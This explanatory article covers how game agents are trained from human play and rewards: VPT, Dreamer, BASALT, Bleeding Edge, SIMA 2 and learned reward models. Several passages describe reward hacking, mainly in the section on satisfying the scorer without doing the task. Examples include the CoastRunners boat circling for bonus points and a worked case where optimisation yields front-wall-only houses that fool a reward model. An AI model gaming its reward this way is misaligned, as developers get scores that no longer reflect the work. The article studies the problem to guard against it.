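For one dataset, contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house from dirt, wood and sand. Many began by making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools. After cloning these 420 hours of play, the agent made 213 times as many crafting tables and 59 times as many planks as the base agent, and collected 7 times as many logs. It also made wooden and stone tools, which the base agent had not.

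The ratio of 213 is so high partly because the base agent seldom made a table. If the ratio applies to the base agent's earlier rate of 0.19 an hour, the new agent made about 40 an hour, seven times as many as the contractors. Players don't need that many tables, so the ratio is better evidence of a changed habit than of better play.

The other set was the 3,000 hours of early play from the web video, all from the first five minutes of a recording. Fine-tuning on it had a much smaller effect. The agent made 2.5 times as many crafting tables, 6.1 times as many planks and 4.3 times as many logs, but showed no new behaviour. The base agent had already trained on these recordings, so the extra training mainly changed how often it did things it could already do. In the formula for the base agent, the weights P(g | h) moved towards the goals of players who had just started a game.

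Making stone tools also depended on what the agent had learned from the web, though less obviously. Baker and colleagues took base agents that had trained on different amounts of data and trained them further to imitate the house-building recordings. Only the agent that had first trained on all 70,000 hours then made stone tools. The longer the base agent had trained, the better the results of this second stage, even though its unprompted play had stopped improving a third of the way through, so it was evidently still learning things that didn't show in its ordinary play.

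The smallest VPT model crafted the most when it played on its own, but after cloning on house-building, the largest model did best. Judging a base agent by its free play can therefore underestimate how well it will do after further training.

None of these cloned agents made iron tools or found diamonds. Agents did so only after fine-tuning with the reward, and the reward was not enough on its own. The run that started from the base agent reached iron ore but never smelted it. Diamonds were found only when the early-game stage came first, even though that stage had added no visible skill of its own.

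The better starting point was also hard to predict. In a preliminary comparison, an agent trained to imitate house-building earned reward faster at first, but the early-game agent overtook it after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron. The house-building instructions allowed only wooden or stone tools, so those recordings probably contained little work with iron.

### Forgetting a skill before it earns anything

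The agent trained without a KL term learned to make only the four items that the agent it started from could already make. Baker and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while it learns new ones.

All of an agent's skills share the same weights, so the updates that teach it to collect logs reliably can also damage its ability to use a furnace. The agent has no ore yet, so it gets no reward for using a furnace, and the reward does nothing to preserve that skill. By the time the agent could use the skill, the updates may have destroyed it.

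At the learning rate used in the other runs, the agent without a KL term did not learn to collect logs. Baker and colleagues tried five rates and reported the best, which was about a seventh of the standard one. They suspect that the KL term also prevents overly large changes early in training, before the value function has learned to predict anything. In this comparison the term was very useful, but some of its benefit may have come from steadier and faster learning.

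### Two ways to penalise a change in behaviour

For two distributions *p* and *q* over actions, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose an agent used to hit a tree half the time and walk past it half the time, but after fine-tuning always hits it. Then KL(new ‖ old) is log 2, or 0.69, but KL(old ‖ new) is infinite because the new policy never walks past the tree. A penalty on KL(new ‖ old) mainly discourages actions that the old policy hardly ever took, while a penalty on KL(old ‖ new) mainly discourages dropping actions that it did take.

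The effect of each penalty is easiest to calculate for a single choice. Write π₀(a) for the old probability of an action, π(a) for the new one and *r*(a) for the reward. The usual method maximises the average reward minus β times KL(new ‖ old):

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1, which adds a constant μ to the conditions for a maximum. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

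$$r(a) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + 1\right) - \mu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

An action's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(reward/β). If the reward is the logarithm of the action's chance of success and β is 1, this is exactly the policy you get by prompting for success. A β below 1 has the same effect as guidance with strength 1/β − 1.

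VPT penalises KL(old ‖ new) instead, with a coefficient ρ. It maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \rho \sum_a \pi_0(a) \log \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with ν as the constant, now gives

$$r(a) + \rho\,\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)} - \nu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(a) = \frac{\rho\,\pi_0(a)}{\nu - r(a)}$$

The constant ν has to be larger than the highest reward, and its value is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1.

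Suppose three actions have old probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the first earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, and the penalty coefficient is 0.2. The usual penalty multiplies the first action's weight by *e*⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to 97%. With VPT's penalty, ν is 1.047 and the first action's probability rises to 85%.

| Action | Old policy | KL(new ‖ old), coefficient 0.2 | KL(old ‖ new), coefficient 0.2 | KL(old ‖ new), coefficient 0.027 |
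|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with a reward of 1 | 20% | 97.4% | 84.7% | 97.9% |
| Second, no reward | 60% | 2.0% | 11.5% | 1.6% |
| Third, no reward | 20% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 0.5% |

Neither formula makes an old action impossible, but they differ greatly when the reward is large. If the first action earned 4, the reward for an iron pickaxe, the usual penalty would leave the other two with about a hundred-millionth of their old probability, while VPT's would leave them with 5% of it. VPT's penalty therefore keeps an unrewarded skill common enough for the agent to use it occasionally, and the skill may become useful later.

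When all actions earn the same reward, both formulas return the old policy unchanged. VPT used the KL penalty mainly for this reason. Reinforcement learning often includes a bonus for acting more randomly, so that the agent keeps exploring when it doesn't know which action is better, but random keypresses achieve little in Minecraft, as the run from random weights showed. With the KL penalty, an agent with no reason to prefer one action over another does what players usually do in that situation, which is far more likely to make progress.

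Baker and colleagues found that a high KL coefficient prevented the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low one did not protect its skills. They started the coefficient at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 training rounds, which reduced it to about 0.03. The last column of the table shows that the reward dominates almost completely by the end, even with this kind of penalty. The KL term protected VPT's skills while the agent was learning to use them, but it was not meant to keep the agent's final behaviour close to that of human players.

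These formulas describe a single choice with known rewards. A real agent makes thousands of choices in a row, estimates their values from experience and stores everything it learns in shared weights, so it follows the formulas only roughly.

### Whether reward teaches skills or selects them

If the old probability is zero, both formulas leave it at zero, as does repeated imitation of successes. In practice, the agent can receive a reward only for something it has done. On this view, the agent learns its skills from recordings of people, and fine-tuning with a reward selects among those skills.

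The agent's failure to smelt iron supports this. After fine-tuning from the base agent, VPT could mine iron ore and make a furnace, so it had the materials and equipment it needed. The web videos also included players using furnaces. Baker and colleagues think the agent's initial probability of smelting an ingot was too low.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Smelting takes roughly five steps: opening the furnace, putting in the ore, adding fuel, waiting, and taking out the ingot. Suppose the agent gets one chance per episode and does each step correctly with probability 0.05. It would complete all five in about three of every ten million episodes, so in 1.4 million it would probably never make an ingot.

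If further cloning doubled the probability of each of the five steps to 0.1, the whole sequence would become 32 times as likely, and the expected number of successes would rise from 0.4 to 14. If forgetting halved each probability instead, the sequence would be only 1/32 as likely. Small differences in the starting policy can therefore determine whether the agent succeeds often enough to learn from the reward.

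It is less clear how the early-game recordings helped with iron, since many players will not have reached it in their first five minutes. The recordings may have helped indirectly, because an agent that makes its furnace sooner and in more episodes has more chances to try using it.

Fine-tuning with a reward can produce new behavior overall, even though each step only selects among actions that the current policy already takes fairly often. No version of VPT trained only by imitation went from an empty inventory to a diamond pickaxe. With the reward, the agent first learned to collect wood reliably, so it reached the crafting table more often and got more practice with tools. Over successive stages, this selection led it into situations that the original policy almost never reached.

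The final agent explored caves, mined in efficient patterns, returned to crafting tables it had placed earlier and burned old wooden pickaxes as fuel. Some players do these things too, so the agent may have learned them from the videos. Baker and colleagues did not test whether any of these behaviors was absent from the training data.

Agents can also learn skills from reward without human examples. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment along with a policy. Dreamer learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. Every agent trained on the game for the paper found them within 100 million steps, less than 1% of the steps in VPT's fine-tuning.

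The two results are not directly comparable, because Dreamer's developers used a setting that made blocks easier to break. They did so because a policy that acts partly at random struggles to hold a key down for long, which also kept the untrained version of VPT from collecting wood. Dreamer also learns from everything it observes, including the long stretches without a reward.

The two views are therefore compatible. Trial and error can build a skill from nothing if the agent can easily reach its first success by accident. That is unlikely when the agent uses a mouse and keyboard and the recipe takes thousands of actions, so training on human play has to make the first successes likely. How much an agent learns from the reward depends on the controls, the spacing of the rewards and the starting policy, so VPT's results alone can't show how much agents learn from rewards in general.

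### The same stages in other agents

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, combined human play with reward before VPT did, and VPT's KL term comes from that work. AlphaStar's developers first trained it to imitate people's replays, then had it compete against other versions of itself. As in VPT, human play gave the agent a competent starting point for a game in which random actions seldom win. Baker and colleagues point out that StarCraft is one of the few games with large existing collections of play that include the actions, so AlphaStar did not need an inverse dynamics model.

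VPT's sequence of broad training, narrower cloning and reward has since become common, though the details differ. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that first learns to predict video of Minecraft from 2,541 hours of OpenAI's contractor recordings. It then learns to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or opening a furnace. Finally, it practises inside its own predictions instead of in the real game. A robot could train the same way without the risk of breaking anything.

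Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its test episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. VPT's rates were far higher, even though Dreamer 4 had an hour per episode, but VPT had practised in the real game for 1.4 million episodes. Dreamer 4 still takes a task prompt after fine-tuning, and during the test a fixed series of prompts led it from one item to the next. Reward fine-tuning can therefore strengthen many prompted behaviours at once instead of building in a single goal.

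Hafner and colleagues report that the last stage helped more with the harder items. Greater reliability at each step could produce this pattern without any new skills. If practice raises the reliability of each step from 90% to 97%, the success rate on a ten-step task roughly doubles, from 35% to 74%, while the rate on a thirty-step task rises nearly tenfold, from 4% to 40%.

Hafner and colleagues also penalise KL(new ‖ old), the reverse of the direction VPT uses, to keep the policy within the range of reasonable behaviour. This constraint suits an agent that trains on a model's predictions. Luo and colleagues note that a policy can exploit errors in a learned simulator, and Dreamer 4's model sometimes changes inventory items from one moment to the next. Its predictions are probably least reliable for strange actions. To limit forgetting, Hafner and colleagues freeze most of the network and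 train only the parts that choose actions and estimate values.

Several agents from 2026 start with a vision-language model. Luo and colleagues describe one of them, Gamer, which trained first on about 2,400 hours of play from several games, then on about 1,000 hours of annotated play from the role-playing game *Honkai: Star Rail*, and finally with rewards that a program could verify. On two quests kept out of training, its success rate at reaching milestones rose between the first stage and the last, from 34% to 80% on one quest and from 48% to 84% on the other. These gains combine the effects of the annotated play and the rewards, so they do not show how much each contributed.

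In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took models that could already operate a computer, fine-tuned them on 6,044 recordings of gameplay, and then trained them with rewards in artificial games. Luo and colleagues report that there were 16 of these games and that the trained agent succeeded in 38% of a set of Minecraft tasks, compared with 13% for the best competing agent. During the reward stage, the agent used more actions that combine several keys and mouse inputs. Ouyang and colleagues also found that training on a wider range of artificial games improved the agent's play in games outside the training set.

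*HiSTEVE 1.0* measures the contribution of each stage most directly. Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) taught a vision-language model facts about Minecraft, trained it to imitate players, and then fine-tuned it with a reward. They also built a planning system that gives the agent one short task at a time, checks whether the agent has finished it, and records its progress.

| Version | Success on short tasks | Success on long tasks |
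|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| With knowledge of Minecraft | 65.1% | 14.3% |
| With knowledge and reward | 80.7% | 14.3% |
| With knowledge, reward and the planning system | 85.0% | 25.0% |

The reward stage raised success rates on short tasks, such as mining, fighting, crafting and smelting, by more than 15 percentage points, but did not measurably improve them on long tasks. There were only 14 long tasks, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed. The result is plausible, though, because an agent that does each short task well can still lose track of which one comes next.

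Tang and colleagues also had to decide which actions in a failed attempt to penalise. They started several attempts from the same situation and compared each one's score with the group's average. If an agent places the ore correctly but then drops the ingot, this comparison penalises the whole attempt, including the correct placement. So they also compared successful and failed attempts at the point where they diverged, matching them by inventory, open menu and cursor position.

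Most of this stage concerned menus, so the agent risked forgetting how to move and fight. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues mixed in examples of ordinary play and added a KL term:

$$L = L_{\text{branch}} + \lambda_{\text{world}}\,L_{\text{world}} + \lambda_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term rewards the better attempts, the second trains on the examples of ordinary play, and the third, the KL term, keeps the policy close to a fixed earlier version, π_ref. The second term protects old skills differently from the KL term, because its examples include situations that the agent might not encounter while it trains on menus.

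## Where the reward comes from when no program can state the goal

OpenAI could write VPT's reward as a program because code can check whether the agent has a diamond pickaxe in its inventory. It is much harder to write a program that checks whether the agent has built a nice house. A developer could reward the agent for every block it places, but the agent could earn that reward by piling blocks in a heap. If the developer added rules about walls, a roof and a door, the agent could still satisfy them with an ugly house in the middle of the road.

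People can recognise a nice house without a rule that defines one, so developers can use human judgements in place of a program. They show people recordings of an agent and train a network, called a reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate each recording. Reinforcement learning then uses the network's output as the reward.

### Minecraft tasks described in plain English

Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a contest for goals of this kind. A short description in English defines each of its four Minecraft tasks, and entrants get no reward function:

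- Find a cave.
- Make a waterfall and take a scenic photograph of it.
- Build an animal pen beside a village house and lure a pair of animals into it.
- Build a new house in the style of the village, without damaging the village.

The last task includes a prohibition. Hindsight relabelling can hardly teach one, but a judge who watches the recording can penalise a broken window.

Shah and colleagues argue that a designer writes a reward by hand with a few situations in mind, but the agent is then trained as if that reward defined the best behaviour in every situation. In their example, an agent trained on the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, learned to circle forever collecting power-ups for bonus points and never finished the race. They would rather treat the reward as one piece of evidence about what the designer wants, along with demonstrations and comparisons.

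They chose Minecraft partly because an agent can survive there for a long time without doing anything that resembles the task. In simpler games, including many Atari games, an agent that doesn't play well soon dies or gets stuck, so even agents driven only by curiosity tend to score highly.

To rank the entries, a judge reads the task description, watches recordings of two agents and chooses the one that did the task better. TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, converts these choices into scores and estimates how uncertain each score is. The organisers rescale the scores for each task to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then average each entry's scores across tasks.

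### How the entries compared with people

In the first contest, in 2021, teams received 40 to 80 demonstrations per task, according to *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021). The 2022 contest provided far more demonstrations and also let teams start from VPT. Sixty-three teams took part. These are some of the scores that Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report:

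| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert player 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Expert player 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' cloned agent | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
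| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The winning team, GoUp, did not learn a reward. Its members noticed that every task requires the agent to walk around, find a target, and then do the job. They used a fine-tuned VPT for walking, trained networks to spot targets such as animals, and wrote ordinary code for the parts they could describe. UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the situation most like its own and copied what the player did there.

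KAIROS and KABasalt worked on reward models trained on human comparisons. Both scored slightly below the organisers' cloned agent, but the contest's advisers gave them research prizes. Their scores are weak evidence against the method, because the rules allowed at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of training on one old graphics processor for all four tasks. KABasalt's main contribution was to make VPT work with existing reinforcement learning software.

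Judges also answered more specific questions about each pair of recordings. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, found that GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' rate, but did poorly on every other criterion, including choice of location and quality of the photograph. A program that checked only for falling water would not have detected those failures. A single narrow question can also mislead. Milani and colleagues expect an agent that acts at random to score poorly on everything except causing the least harm, presumably because it accomplishes so little.

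Human judgement is slow, though. The 3,049 comparisons in this dataset took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each. VPT's reward training used 1.4 million episodes. Judging each of them once, in pairs, would take about 63,000 hours at that pace. A reward model is useful because people need to judge only a small sample of recordings, and the network can then score the rest.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

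People find it easier to say which of two recordings is better than to give each a mark out of ten. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each recording τ has a hidden score *r*(τ), and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

This is the Elo formula in different units, with one unit of *r* equal to about 174 Elo points. The reward model is a network that computes *r*. Training adjusts it to minimise

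$$L(r) = -\sum_{(\tau_w,\,\tau_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(\tau_w) - r(\tau_l)\big)$$

where τ_w is the recording the person preferred in each pair and τ_l is the other one. If the network scores the preferred recording 2 points higher, it predicts the person's choice with 88% probability and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred recording 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

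Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own. The loss also poorly determines the spread of the scores. If the labels never contradict each other, the network can always reduce the loss by moving the scores further apart. Developers therefore usually penalise large weights and rescale the scores before using them as rewards.

### Training a game agent to take one of three exits

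In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied the whole sequence of cloning, comparisons and reward to *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game for the Xbox. Players start each match on a small island and leave it by one of three jump pads, each of which throws them to a different part of the main island. Recorded players use all three, but the researchers wanted an agent that always uses the same one. A good player takes about ten seconds to reach a pad.

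They first trained a policy with 103 million parameters to imitate the play in 9,875 hours of ordinary matches. In 1,000 test episodes, this base agent reached a pad 56% of the time. It reached the middle pad most often, as players do. An agent that pressed buttons at random never reached a pad. Jelley and colleagues attribute many of the base agent's failures to differences between the recordings and the test. For example, the recordings show 13 playable characters, while the test used only one.

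They then continued cloning on 300 selected successful recordings of that character, 100 for each pad. The agent reached a pad in 89% of episodes and used the three pads more evenly. A network trained on the same 300 recordings without the earlier stage failed about twice as often. When that network missed a pad and hit the wall behind it, it kept running into the wall, while the pretrained agent sometimes turned round and tried again. None of the 300 recordings showed such a mistake, so the pretrained agent must have learned from the broader data how to recover.

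To get comparisons, the researchers recorded 2,400 of the agent's own attempts, 1,000 for training the reward model and the rest for testing it. A program, rather than a person, ranked attempts that reached the chosen pad first, those that reached another pad second, and those that reached none last. Within each group, it ranked shorter attempts higher. Because every recording can be paired with every other, 1,000 attempts yield 499,500 comparisons.

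The reward model took the cloned agent's internal features as input. After training on only about 100 comparisons, which Jelley and colleagues estimate a person could label in under an hour, it ordered more than 90% of the test pairs correctly. A reward model that received random combinations of pixels instead was less accurate and much less consistent. Features that help a network predict what players do are evidently also useful for evaluating what an agent did.

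The last stage was reinforcement learning. As in VPT's fine-tuning, the loss weighted the agent's actions by how well they turned out. Here, though, every action in an attempt had the same weight, which was the reward model's score for the whole attempt, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The agent played 9,600 episodes, about a day of real-time play, and the researchers updated only the last layers of its network. When the reward favoured the left pad, the agent learned to go there consistently, even with a reward model trained on 100 comparisons.

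When the reward favoured the right pad, the agent's success rate reached only about 40% after the same day of training. The difference comes from how the agent behaved before this stage. Each episode begins at one of four points, two of them on the right-hand side of the island, and only 1% of the agent's earlier successful runs to the right pad had started from those two. In half of all episodes, therefore, the agent almost never reached the right pad, so the reward had little to reinforce.

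Jelley and colleagues solved this by adding a stage, which they call preference fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. They scored the 1,000 training attempts with the reward model and trained the agent to imitate the best 20%. The agent then used the right pad often enough for reinforcement learning to work. With no more reinforcement learning than before, it learned to use whichever pad the researchers chose, left or right, in nearly 100% of episodes.

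Training on the 300 selected recordings had caused part of the problem, because it made the agent more reliable but reduced the variety of its routes. When the researchers skipped that stage and trained the base agent with the same reward models, its results for the two pads were more alike, but it learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate.

The experiment shows that a reward model can redirect a cloned agent, but it doesn't test whether one can capture a goal that no program can state. Here a program stated the goal exactly, and its labels had none of the carelessness or inconsistency of human judgments. In the first BASALT contest, human judges called 80% of comparisons a draw, and a draw gives little information about which behaviour to reinforce.

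### Marking moments of progress

Comparing whole recordings works less well when the recordings have little in common. If one agent fetched a cup and another counted chairs, a preference between them means little. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team faced this problem in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where people gave an agent whatever instructions or questions they liked in a simulated house.

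The team first trained an agent to imitate recordings of two people, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. People then gave instructions to the agent, and raters watched recordings of these sessions and marked the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. When the instruction was to put a tissue roll on the bathtub, for example, raters marked picking up the roll as progress and dropping it on the floor as a mistake. They left about 14 marks per five-minute episode, for a total of 5.1 million.

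Each mark works as a comparison between two moments in the same episode. If a rater marked progress between times *t* and *t*′, the situation at *t*′ should have a higher score than the one at *t*, and the opposite holds for a mistake. The Interactive Agents Team trained a network *U* on such pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, then rewarded the agent at each step for the change in *U*:

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t}), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = U(x_{\le T}) - U(x_{\le 0})$$

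Here *x*_(≤t) is everything the agent has seen and heard up to time *t*. The sum depends only on the first and last values of *U*, which gives some protection against loops like the one in CoastRunners. If picking up the roll raises *U* by 2 and dropping it lowers *U* by 2, the agent gains nothing by repeating the two actions. But if the network lowers *U* by only 1 for a drop, the agent gains a point every cycle.

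A reward model could also learn to give high scores to skilful-looking movement regardless of the instruction. To discourage this, the team sometimes swapped the instruction for one from another episode, or replaced the agent's spoken answer, and trained the model to treat the mismatched result as bad behaviour.

During reinforcement learning, the program recreated recorded episodes and replayed the person's instructions while the agent acted freely. The person in the recording couldn't respond to what the agent did, so the agent couldn't learn to ask clarifying questions this way. The team also kept training the agent to imitate human play while training it on the reward.

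On a test of placing one object next to another, cloning stopped improving the agent after about 700,000 updates. Adding the reward then roughly doubled its success rate. The rewarded agent also did better on all six automatic tests than a purely cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters. When people gave the rewarded agent instructions live and judged the results, it succeeded more often than the cloned agent and about 92% as often as a person in the same role.

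The team also trained agents on hand-written rewards for the six automatic tests. These agents did well on the tests but struggled with people, whose requests are far more varied than the scripted instructions. The agents' test scores improved measurably more than the ability they were supposed to represent, and by a wide margin.

### SIMA 2 and its checkable tasks

Google DeepMind's SIMA agents follow instructions in many commercial 3D games, using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. SIMA 1 (2024) could carry out short commands such as "go to the campfire". But it learned language from the descriptions attached to its training recordings, and it often failed when the wording or the game was new. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes its successor, a version of Google's Gemini model fine-tuned to play.

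Most of the gameplay data come from people. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, so their descriptions, like relabelled goals, may not match what they intended at the time. Others played in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other following them, so the instruction always came before the action. Gemini added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good recordings so that SIMA 2 could learn to explain itself and plan while playing.

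The next stage was reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check. Contractors explored random situations in the games and suggested tasks there, and the team removed those that a person could not finish in time. Outside programs can seldom access a commercial game's internal state, so the checking programs mostly read text on the screen, such as a message that the player has collected an item.

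In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced players, though it remained noticeably weaker at combat and gathering resources. Most of its ability to act came from this training. Without it, the small Gemini model that SIMA 2 is based on completed 3% of the tasks, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7%. The training also lowered the small model's scores on tests of coding, mathematics and science by a relative 8%, 15% and 20%, respectively.

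The SIMA team also tested the agent in two games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. SIMA 2 also did clearly better than SIMA 1 in ASKA, a recent game about building a Viking village. On a subset of the tasks, people who had never played these games succeeded on their first attempts about 19% of the time in Minecraft and 32% in ASKA. The team cautions against reading too much into the comparison between people and agents, because people tended to run out of time, while the agents tended to search in the wrong places.

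### A model that sets the tasks and marks the results

Contractors and checking programs are both hard to provide for every new game. In ASKA, the SIMA team replaced them with Gemini:

1. One Gemini model receives the current situation and proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the recording and gives it a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
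4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The scoring instructions cover whether the agent finished the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted them until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. The team can also pass the scores to the model that sets tasks, which then proposes more practice on the agent's weak skills.

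To measure improvement, the team first ran the cycle on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it passed them all and scored higher on average than people who had played ASKA for several hours.

Gemini supplied both the training reward and these final scores, so they don't show whether the agent played better or only learned behaviour that Gemini overrates. A second test is more convincing. After practising on tasks Gemini had chosen, the agent followed a person's instructions through the early stages of a new game. It built a shelter within an hour, getting well past the point that SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2 reached. Generous scoring can't explain this result, because the game itself determines whether a shelter exists.

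The objective comes from a different place in each of these projects:

| Project | Who sets the task | What produces the score | How an agent could score well without doing the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASALT | Organisers, in a paragraph | Judges comparing recordings | Build something that looks right only from the recorded angle |
| *Bleeding Edge* agent | Researchers, with a ranking rule | Reward model trained on the rule | Exploit a feature that happened to accompany success |
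| DeepMind's house agent | The person giving instructions | Reward model trained on raters' marks | Repeat a step that the model overrates |
| SIMA 2, main training | Mostly contractors | Program that reads the screen | Trigger the right message by accident |
| SIMA 2 in ASKA | Gemini | Gemini | Do anything that Gemini mistakes for success |

### How an agent can satisfy the scorer without doing the task

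A reward model can be accurate on nearly every recording it receives and still fail as a reward, because training searches for whatever scores highest, including the model's mistakes. Suppose an agent builds a proper house in 20% of its attempts, builds only a front wall in 0.1%, and otherwise builds nothing. The reward model gives a house 0.8 and an empty plot 0. It gives the lone wall a score of 1, because every good house in its training data was filmed from the front. If the developers repeatedly pick the highest-scoring of several attempts for the agent to copy, they get the following:

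| Attempts to choose from | Proper house | Front wall only | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 88% | 1% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 0.93 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 1.00 |

The average score rises in every row, but the share of proper houses peaks and then collapses. Nobody who saw only the score would notice the collapse. The mistake affected one attempt in a thousand, so a test on ordinary recordings would probably have missed it too.

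One reward model that Jelley and colleagues tested appears to have learned the wrong criterion. It received random combinations of pixels and was meant to prefer runs to the right pad. With more comparisons, its accuracy on new pairs fell to about 20%, far worse than guessing. Of the successful runs to that pad, 84% had started from the same point, and the researchers suspect that the model learned to prefer short runs from there, wherever they ended. The models that used the cloned agent's features avoided this error, although they had trained on the same unbalanced recordings.

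Checking programs also make mistakes. A message can appear on the screen because the agent pressed the right key by chance. In its evaluations, the SIMA team therefore required the text to stay visible for several seconds on some tasks, and on others limited how many actions the agent could take after finishing. An agent that opens the right menu by chance and keeps pressing keys now fails. SIMA 1's success rate fell under the stricter tests, although the tasks had also become harder in other ways.

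Developers usually correct a learned reward by collecting more human judgments. They record the trained agent, have people compare the new recordings, and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. In the invented example, the front walls would now be common enough in the recordings for judges to see and reject them. Jelley and colleagues note that Meta went through five versions of its reward model in this way for Llama 2, a language model. In each round, judges can catch only the tricks they can see in a recording, so they would not notice a missing back wall if the agent always filmed the house from the street.

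## How to tell what the agent is trying to do

Even a reward that is always correct doesn't determine which goal the trained agent will pursue, because several goals can earn the same reward during training. An agent is goal-directed to the extent that it chooses actions for their results. For example, if a river blocks the way to a tree, an agent trying to reach the tree goes around the river, while an agent that only repeats a habit keeps walking into the water.

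People use "the agent's goal" for four different things. Take a hypothetical Minecraft agent that a user tells to collect wood:

| Meaning of "goal" | In this agent | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| What the prompt names | Collect wood | Read the prompt |
| What the training score measures | Number of logs in the inventory | Read the training code |
| What best predicts the agent's behaviour | Reach the nearest tall brown object | Test the agent where different goals call for different actions |
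| What the network represents | Internal numbers that encode where that object is and steer the agent towards it | Change the numbers and see whether the agent goes elsewhere |

All four can differ, and the network may not represent a goal at all. An agent can behave as if it had a goal because many small rules happen to lead to the same outcome.

### Whether an imitator has goals or only simulates people who do

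According to an argument first made about language models, a network trained only to predict has no goal of its own. It simulates people who have goals, as a novelist can write a convincing thief without planning to steal anything. Applied to a cloned game agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. Behavioural cloning scores only the network's predictions of the next action. Whether the player gets the wood does not enter the loss.
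2. The same network can continue the play of someone building a house or of someone burning one down, depending on the history it receives.
3. A goal that belonged to the network would stay the same when the history changed.
4. The goals therefore belong to the simulated players and not to the network.

The first premise holds for a network trained once on fixed recordings, but it is weaker when the network's output can affect later training data. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* gives the example of a language model that finds a good way to explain a formula. People repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, the next model trains on those, and training reinforces the computation that produced the explanation. The paper adds that the model doesn't need to want anything for this to happen. Researchers sometimes train game agents on earlier agents' play too, as Lifshitz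 and colleagues did for STEVE-1, but a single round gives the effect little chance to build up.

The first premise fails after fine-tuning with a reward, because that loss weights each action by its result. A defender can reply that the reward only changes whom the network simulates, as *Janus Simulators* claims about ChatGPT. The KL penalty formulas fit this reading, since the reward reweights actions the old policy already took. But VPT's fine-tuned agent made iron pickaxes more reliably than the contractors did, so the player it simulates would have to be better than they were.

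The third premise is also open to doubt. A contractor who takes on a different job every week still pursues the goal of each job. So the argument gives a reason to think a cloned agent has no lasting goal, but it does not rule out that some part of the agent pursues a goal during an episode.

There is also an argument that copying goal-seekers well requires seeking goals:

1. Skilled players choose actions for their results.
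2. Minecraft generates new terrain for every world, so a network cannot memorise the right action for every situation.
3. To predict a skilled player on new terrain, the network must therefore work out which actions lead to the player's goal.
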